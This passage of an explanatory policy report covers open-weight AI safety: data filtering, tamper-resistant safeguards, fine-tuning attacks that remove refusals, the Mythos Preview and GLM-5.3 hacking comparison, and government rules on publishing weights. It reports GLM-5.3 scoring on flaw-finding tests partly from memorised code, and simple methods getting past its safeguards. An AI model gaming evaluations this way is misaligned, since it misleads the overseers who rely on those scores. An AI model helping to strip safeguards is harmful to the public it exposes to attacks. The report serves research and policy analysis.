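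This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create. A filtered model can also use hazardous information it is given, for example through a search tool. A safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

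OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and then compared the two. The models performed about equally well on general benchmarks and in biology, so halving the data made no clear difference.

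The two findings are compatible. A fact that appears in hundreds of papers will still appear in many of them after a developer discards half. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every relevant document and accepted losing harmless ones too. Their comparison also isolated the effect of filtering much better, because their models differed only in the training data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products. But their result covers only small models with weak general abilities, and a stronger model may be able to infer more of the missing information.

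Research published in 2026 mostly supports thorough filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering suppressed the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, though their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could publish a filtered model and teach the missing material to a second version for trusted users. Teaching that material would take fairly few resources for the developer but many for an attacker.

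Filtering may protect specialised biology models less well, since they learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that an attacker may be able to recover the abilities that filtering removed by fine-tuning the model. Filtering is also a poor defence against behaviour that needs no specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic.

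### Safeguards that resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove from a finished model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost much of its ability poses little threat. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests.

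Every model had at least one weakness that raised its score above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while outside testers break the best ones within several hundred.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* introduces a newer method, PATCHER. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to be harmful and records how its weights change. The developer then trains the original to stay safe even when those changes are added to its weights, and repeats the process. Earlier methods simulated a new attack for every small correction, so simulating long attacks took too much compute. PATCHER reuses each simulated attack for many corrections.

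The protection works much better against some attacks than others. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, a small protected model complied with 18 percent of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56 percent for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on a different dataset, which an attacker could choose instead, the protected model complied with 71 percent and the ordinary one with 76 percent.

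Attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model have had similar trouble. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the effects of some of the best methods, which suggests that these methods hide the knowledge instead of deleting it.

Acting earlier, during training, seems more promising. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted ordinary training with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting such text. An attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to make a billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered one as they did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some damage to the model's other knowledge, though less in larger models. The billion-parameter model was tiny by current standards, and no comparable result exists yet for a model near the size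 of Kimi K3. A developer would also not want to remove medicine as a whole.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's study set no precedent that other developers had to follow. The available disclosures differ too much in age and detail for a ranking.

| Developer | Model | What is public about its safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, 2025 | A peer-reviewed paper that discusses jailbreaks and fine-tuning |
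| Alibaba | Qwen3, 2025 | Little about how the company trained it to be safe |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 2026 | Hacking tests by British and American government institutes; training data undisclosed |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, 2026 | Detailed results, and a statement that it met the company's release thresholds |
| Google | Gemma, 2024 | How often it refuses unsafe requests |
| Mistral | Models up to early 2026 | Little about how the company trained them to be safe |

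Only the rows for Moonshot and Meta describe a leading model from 2026. The others cover earlier practice, and later releases may have come with more testing. The entries for Alibaba and Mistral are based on Hossain and colleagues, who listed the safety training of the Qwen and Mistral models they tested as unknown.

Meta's disclosure may come closest to OpenAI's, because Meta's framework requires it to fine-tune an open-weight model for hacking before judging the risk. Meta promised a full report when it released the weights, and whether outsiders can check the result depends on that report. Outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot filtered anything hazardous out of Kimi K3's training data, and the government institutes' tests of the model covered only hacking.

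Cost may explain some of the differences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that fine-tuning attacks require so much computing that they are hard to run on large numbers of models. That is a fair excuse for a university group or a site like Hugging Face that hosts thousands of altered models, but a weak one for a company that has just paid to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

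According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model's harmful advice more practical, and that fine-tuning can weaken the model's protections further. These warnings identify risks but don't show how capable a deliberately altered version of R1 would be. OpenAI had tried to measure this for gpt-oss.

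## Did withholding Claude Mythos Preview buy time?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at attacking software, and gave access only to selected defenders. On 28 August the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did almost as well as Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks. Anthropic's decision did buy time, probably four to five months and perhaps more. But defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them, and nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented.

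### Who could use Mythos Preview

A software flaw is a mistake in a program's code, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Building an exploit often takes more skill than finding the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that they were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both build the components of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack.

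Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools of this kind, so most defenders went without the model.

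Anthropic was deciding whether to sell access to Claude Mythos Preview to everyone through its own service, not whether to publish the weights, which it has never done for any Claude model. It said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for general access. Even with general access, though, Anthropic could have monitored users and banned attackers, so limiting access probably prevented less harm than withholding a free download of the same model would have.

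### Z.ai announces GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model has 753 billion parameters and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, published in June, so all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had wanted some improvement, since it let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. Z.ai did not expect the model to also become so much better at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

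Z.ai said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (quoted in eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Wagner's organization has ties to Z.ai, with which it later wrote its framework for open-weight models.

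When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had not yet named a licence for the model. It had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and did the same with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters.

### How close are the two models?

Z.ai's benchmark figures can't be used to tell whether withholding Mythos Preview bought time, because they don't include that model. They compare GLM-5.3 with newer American models. (Z.ai lists Anthropic's model as Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen of Reuters attribute the same scores to Mythos 5.) The only direct comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Two other organisations estimated how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models in general.

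| Source | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Anthropic's newer model 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% |
| Z.ai | Average progress towards an exploit (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Anthropic's newer model 78.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% |
| Z.ai | Exploit tasks completed in six hours, adjusted for model speed (ExploitGym) | 130 | Anthropic's newer model 247, GPT-5.6 Sol 293 |
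| Anthropic | Complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview 56 of 410 |
| CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks combined | No single score | About 4 months behind the best American models |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | Best open-weight model | 6–7 months behind closed models |

According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matched the best models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, so Z.ai's percentages don't contradict Anthropic's much lower count of complete exploits. Baptista and Chen pointed out that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results when the company announced them.

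Anthropic's result, 12 percent against 14, is close enough that the difference could be chance. It also comes from one narrow test, based on known flaws in a single component of the Chrome browser. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, reports the result and concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview have now reached malicious users. That conclusion supports both Anthropic's decision in April and its case for government testing of such models. But Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has little commercial reason to announce that a free one is nearly as good.

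CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which doesn't sell models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far on 17 September, and Anthropic said its own findings broadly agreed, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was four months behind American models, including some available only to vetted users. Four months before Z.ai's announcement was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the estimate is consistent with GLM-5.3 roughly matching Mythos Preview.

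The lag Barry estimated for Epoch AI points to January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that estimate is more accurate, GLM-5.3 was not yet a full substitute, and the restriction kept this level of ability from the public for longer than five months.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

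Irregular also found a reason to distrust scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code, and in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to the answer. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) notes that Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem may inflate scores for both open and closed models without changing the ranking much.

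GLM-5.3 was still a large step beyond Kimi K3, the best model people could already download. In the British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 had completed none of the most serious attacks on ExploitBench. Z.ai therefore could not have defended releasing GLM-5.3 by pointing to an equivalent public model.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not give a total for those fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

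Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. These are the figures for high- or critical-severity flaws on the same date.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

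(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly.)

Maintainers had fixed 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the count from Anthropic's dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes. Anthropic thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. The delay was mostly because people had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and write a report, and many of the maintainers who received the reports were volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

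These counts stop 14 weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, and for anything reported by 22 May that period had ended by 20 August. Maintainers had probably fixed many of the 530 by then, but all 530 would be only about 14 percent of the nearly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected to prove real. Anthropic presumably reported more over the summer, so the number fixed by 28 August is unknown.

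A fix also protects only people who install it. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted more attacks on known flaws that users had not yet patched.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos Preview deserved the credit. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* disputed the claim that it was better than other models at finding flaws, noted that almost none of its discoveries had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details secret, since describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Schneier's doubt that the model was better than others has some support. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such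 models. Customers also used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

If other tools would have found the same flaws that spring, limiting access to Mythos Preview deserves less credit for the fixes. Mozilla's result is the best evidence that the model added something, though the comparison is with an older Claude model and spans two versions of Firefox. Neither argument weakens Anthropic's main reason for caution, the model's ability to build exploits.

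### Would a general release have sped up imitation?

A general release would have let competitors collect Mythos Preview's answers and train their own models on them. Limiting access to about 200 vetted organisations made that much harder. Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3's additional training, so outsiders can't tell how much it learned from other companies' models.

Z.ai's account of its method suggests that the company didn't need Mythos Preview. It gave the model a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, built partly by AI agents, and rewarded attempts that an automatic grader judged successful. Hacking suits this method because a program can check whether an attack worked. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after publishing GLM-5.2, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent between the two versions. A general release of Mythos Preview in April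 might have sped this up further, but there is no good basis for saying by how much.

Anthropic's publicity may have helped competitors who had no access to the model, because it showed them that an AI model could build complete exploits. Anthropic had also supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which Z.ai later used to measure its progress. Public tests help governments and customers compare models, but they also give competitors a target. There is no evidence that Z.ai changed its plans because of the announcement.

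Anthropic misjudged how long its lead would last. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. China's Z.ai published one that was at least close in less than three months. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios. Two models are not "many", but a developer that expected at least six months to prepare defences would have had less than three.

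### What changed during Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai delayed only the weights. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service from 14 August, though Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. DeepLearning.AI's article says that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, while those of the large model were still to come. Z.ai apparently released a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

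Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests. However, the page for the published weights describes the benchmark settings at length but gives no safety results. It lists the same cyber scores as the announcement two weeks earlier. Z.ai may have reused those figures, but tests by Irregular and Anthropic confirm that the published model is highly capable. Anthropic also found that simple methods usually got past the model's safeguards but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

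The delay therefore seems to have changed the release date much more than the model. Z.ai may have strengthened some refusals in those two weeks, but only comparing the versions from 14 and 28 August could show whether it did. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after its release.

Two weeks also left little time to repair software. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, only 53 were public at that point, while Z.ai kept the others confidential and notified the projects. If repairs took as long as they did for Anthropic's reports, maintainers had time for about one round of fixes before anyone could download the model and search for the remaining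 flaws.

### What people have done with GLM-5.3

Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. Kumari reports that several developers released altered versions within days of the launch.

The documented defensive uses of GLM-5.3 are modest. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. While testing how dangerous the model was, Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown browser flaws, which they reported to the maintainer. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in used GLM-5.2, though it is sometimes cited as another example.

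As of late October, the reported attacks with GLM-5.3 were all in controlled tests. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but Axios reported this before GLM-5.3's weights were released and did not connect it to the model. Two months without a documented case is weak evidence of safety, because Z.ai can't see private use and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

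GLM-5.3's release may still become the best available test of Anthropic's decision. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If investigators trace a rise in successful attacks to GLM-5.3 and its altered versions, the months before August will look valuable, because attackers with similar tools in April would have faced software with fewer fixes. If they find no rise, either the fixes worked or the models help attackers less than Anthropic feared. To tell which, investigators would need to know how many of the flaws found through Glasswing had been fixed by 28 August and how many users had installed the fixes.

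## What have governments asked of developers who publish weights?

The United States, the European Union and China all let developers publish the weights of powerful general-purpose models, but have mostly asked for disclosure, testing or security beforehand. American officials began in 2023 by asking companies to guard unreleased weights. They spent the next year studying whether to limit publication, and have promoted American open-weight models since July 2025. The EU demands the most. It legally requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights.

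The third column of the table shows whether officials compared a model with what was already public, as the marginal-risk argument requires.

| Measure | Effect on publishing weights | Compared with public models? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Companies promised to guard unreleased weights | Yes, including hosted models | Never binding |
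| US executive order, October 2023 | Required reports on the largest models and ordered a study | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Advised monitoring without restriction | Yes | Advice only |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Would have forbidden releases that posed an unreasonable risk | Not with other large AI models | Vetoed |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Left open weights alone | Yes | Withdrawn May 2025 |
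| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Promoted open weights | No | Administration policy |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require disclosure | Not with other AI models | In force; in force from January 2027 |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Excluded open weights | Unclear | Not public when last reported |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, 2026 | Would promote American open models | Only to compare foreign and American ones | In a House committee |
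| EU AI Act, 2024 | Reduces paperwork, except for models with systemic risk | With the most advanced models, open or closed | In force |
| China's "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | Promotes open source | No | In force |
| China's TC260 framework, September 2025 | Warns of risks | No | Advice only |

### Guarding weights that nobody has released

On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2, seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it, and watch for insiders who might leak the files. They also agreed that weights should become public only when the developer intended it and had considered the security risks. This promise addressed accidents like the LLaMA leak but still allowed companies to publish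 models if they wanted to.

The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so the commitments did not cover it. Because the baseline included models that people could use only through a company's own service, the commitments would not apply to a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, even if it were the first at that level with public weights.

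Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications). Companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests.

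A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open-weight model of mid-2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than half the amount that would have triggered a report.

President Biden acknowledged in his executive order that publishing weights has substantial benefits for innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He took no position on whether developers should publish them and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

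### The advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, published its study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA examined how much risk and benefit open weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones.

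NTIA recommended that the government repeatedly collect evidence about what models can do and how people misuse them, compare it with warning levels set in advance, and act if a model crosses one. Possible actions included restricting publication. NTIA left the warning levels to later work.

This put the burden of proof on the government for the time being. Developers could publish weights until it had evidence of danger, much as Stability AI's head of public policy had urged. But evidence of misuse appears after the weights are public and cannot be recalled. Monitoring can therefore prevent harm only if officials test closed models early and use the results to forecast what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

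That takes a capable testing body. CAISI, which tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, does much of this work, but the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that it had no permanent head, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget. CAISI did, however, announce a result for GLM-5.3 in September. Two years after NTIA's report, the government was poorly equipped to follow its advice, and officials had not announced the warning levels NTIA proposed, if they had set them.

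### Who answers for a modified copy?

The strictest American measure covered here was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

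The dispute over open weights was mainly about copies that others had altered. Under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, became responsible for the result as a new developer. Otherwise, the original developer's duty of care extended to the altered copy.

Nearly all the harmful fine-tuning researchers have studied falls below the limit. The "Spicy" version of Llama 2 cost about $220 to make, and even the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a budget under $10 million. SB 1047 would in effect have pushed developers towards worst-case fine-tuning tests.

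Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in Fortune that developers can't predict every use of their models and that the threat of liability would discourage them from sharing. She is right about unusual uses that emerge years later, but her objection is weaker when people remove a model's refusals, which happens to almost every popular open-weight model within days. The person who alters the model may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay for the damage, which weakens the case for making that person solely responsible, even if it sounds fairer.

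Critics also feared that developers would have to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Wiener's early text could be read that way, but he amended it so that developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled.

SB 1047 also used a form of marginal-risk reasoning. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than models covered by the bill. A developer could therefore point to a textbook or a search engine as an alternative source, but not to a rival's equally large model.

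Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored the settings in which people used them. Open weights were not his main reason, so the veto left unresolved how the law should treat modified copies of a model.

### An export rule that moved with open models

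In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some companies from the United States and allied countries. Officials wanted to stop adversaries from obtaining such models through foreign data centres.

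The rule did not apply to published weights. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the rule's computing limit. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had exceeded that limit.

This rule is the clearest case of a government tying a restriction to what was already public. There is no point in making an American company apply for a licence to send a model abroad if a foreign army can download a better one for free. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from the rule. But this reasoning left out whether the next open release would itself be harmful, so the publishers of open models would have set the limit for everyone else without being subject to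 one. It would also have been hard to compare models by ability when one was as uneven as Kimi K3.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would burden American firms and strain relations with other countries.

### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2025 the administration published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It argued that start-ups can build on open models without depending on a supplier, that companies can use them with data they can't send elsewhere, and that researchers need them. It also wanted these models to be American for strategic reasons, because widely used open models could become world standards. The practical steps were modest, such as better access to computing power for academics and start-ups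 and help for small businesses adopting open models.

The White House's artificial intelligence policy plan leaves the choice between open and closed models to the developer. Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) overstated the plan by reporting that it called for developers to make open-weight models freely available. The plan's sentence about free availability only defines such models.

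NTIA had weighed risks against benefits, but the plan's section on open models is almost entirely about benefits. The plan addressed risks in other sections, for example by assigning CAISI to evaluate advanced models. It also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, which had been OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2, from its guidance on AI risk.

Two states passed laws that apply to both open and closed models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for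 others to modify or copy, so publishing weights brings the same duties as opening a hosted service.

SB 53 doesn't forbid any release or hold developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company can't reduce its reported risk by pointing to another company's open release. Meta and OpenAI now use similar pre-AI baselines for some of their thresholds.

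New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after she signed it that December. The final law resembles SB 53 and requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

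Both laws apply to Meta if it publishes a large enough model. They do not cover a small company whose model has dangerous abilities but falls below the computing threshold. They would also be difficult to enforce against a developer abroad that only posts files online.

### A testing programme that leaves open weights out

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for voluntary testing of advanced models' hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and officials test the model on classified benchmarks. The order rules out treating the testing as a licence to develop, publish or distribute models, according to iXBT's *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026).

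The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it did not release it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The known details come from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies on 4 August. According to Axios, the framework defines covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

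Accounts of the exemption differ in scope:

- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models made by American companies.
- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the policy would not apply to open models, without limiting this to American ones.
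- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials had told companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face tests either.

If Axios has the definition right, all three can be true, because the definition excludes open models regardless of where they come from. The difference also matters little in practice, because a Chinese company has no reason to volunteer for an American test. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that American companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

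The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing before release is most useful for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards, yet the framework covers only models whose developers can still add filters or shut them down. Officials wouldn't know what an attacker could do with a new open model once its refusals were removed, even if open models trail closed ones and the government has usually tested a closed model of similar ability months earlier. GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models, but its release still gave the public new hacking ability.

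Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave other reasons, saying that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The position may have softened within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported on 5 August that officials were considering extending the framework to open weights. A week later, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of the most advanced systems, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Coverage would then depend on a comparison with the best closed models,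 similar to the rule that Concordia AI and Z.AI later proposed, and would not extend to a model like GLM-5.3 for the same reason.

The government had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There had also been no public announcement of the extension by early December, so outsiders can't confirm that the exemption still stands in its original form.

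Six companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, which both publish weights, later signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company can apply them to models it runs itself, but not to copies others have downloaded.

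### Restrictions on Chinese laboratories

The administration has considered harsher measures against Chinese developers than against American ones. In 2025 it discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials also considered a public warning against using Chinese models. The administration had issued neither by August 2026, when Axios listed both as options.

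The proposal that got furthest was to add Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. In 2025, a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026). The idea came up again in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring banned NVIDIA chips and distilling American models. Moonshot denied the distillation claim.

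Adding a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts exports to that company, by requiring a licence for them. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) instead describes a listing as effectively cutting off unlicensed American access to a laboratory's models. The department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, an American site. Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek would make it harder for them to buy chips for their next models and might deter some cautious American customers, but it would not remove the models they have already published.

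On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, along with the data-centre company Megaspeed and five related firms. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that this may be the first time an Alibaba unit has been blacklisted. The department cited the risk of chip smuggling, which Alibaba denies. The listing was unrelated to the publication of Qwen's weights. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, the previous additions to the blacklist were in October 2025, so the plan to add DeepSeek apparently remained on hold.

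None of these proposals depends on how dangerous a particular model is. Officials have justified them by citing concerns about smuggled chips, copied models, data security and dependence on China. A harmless Chinese model could therefore face restrictions while an American model with stronger hacking abilities faced none.

### Bills in Congress

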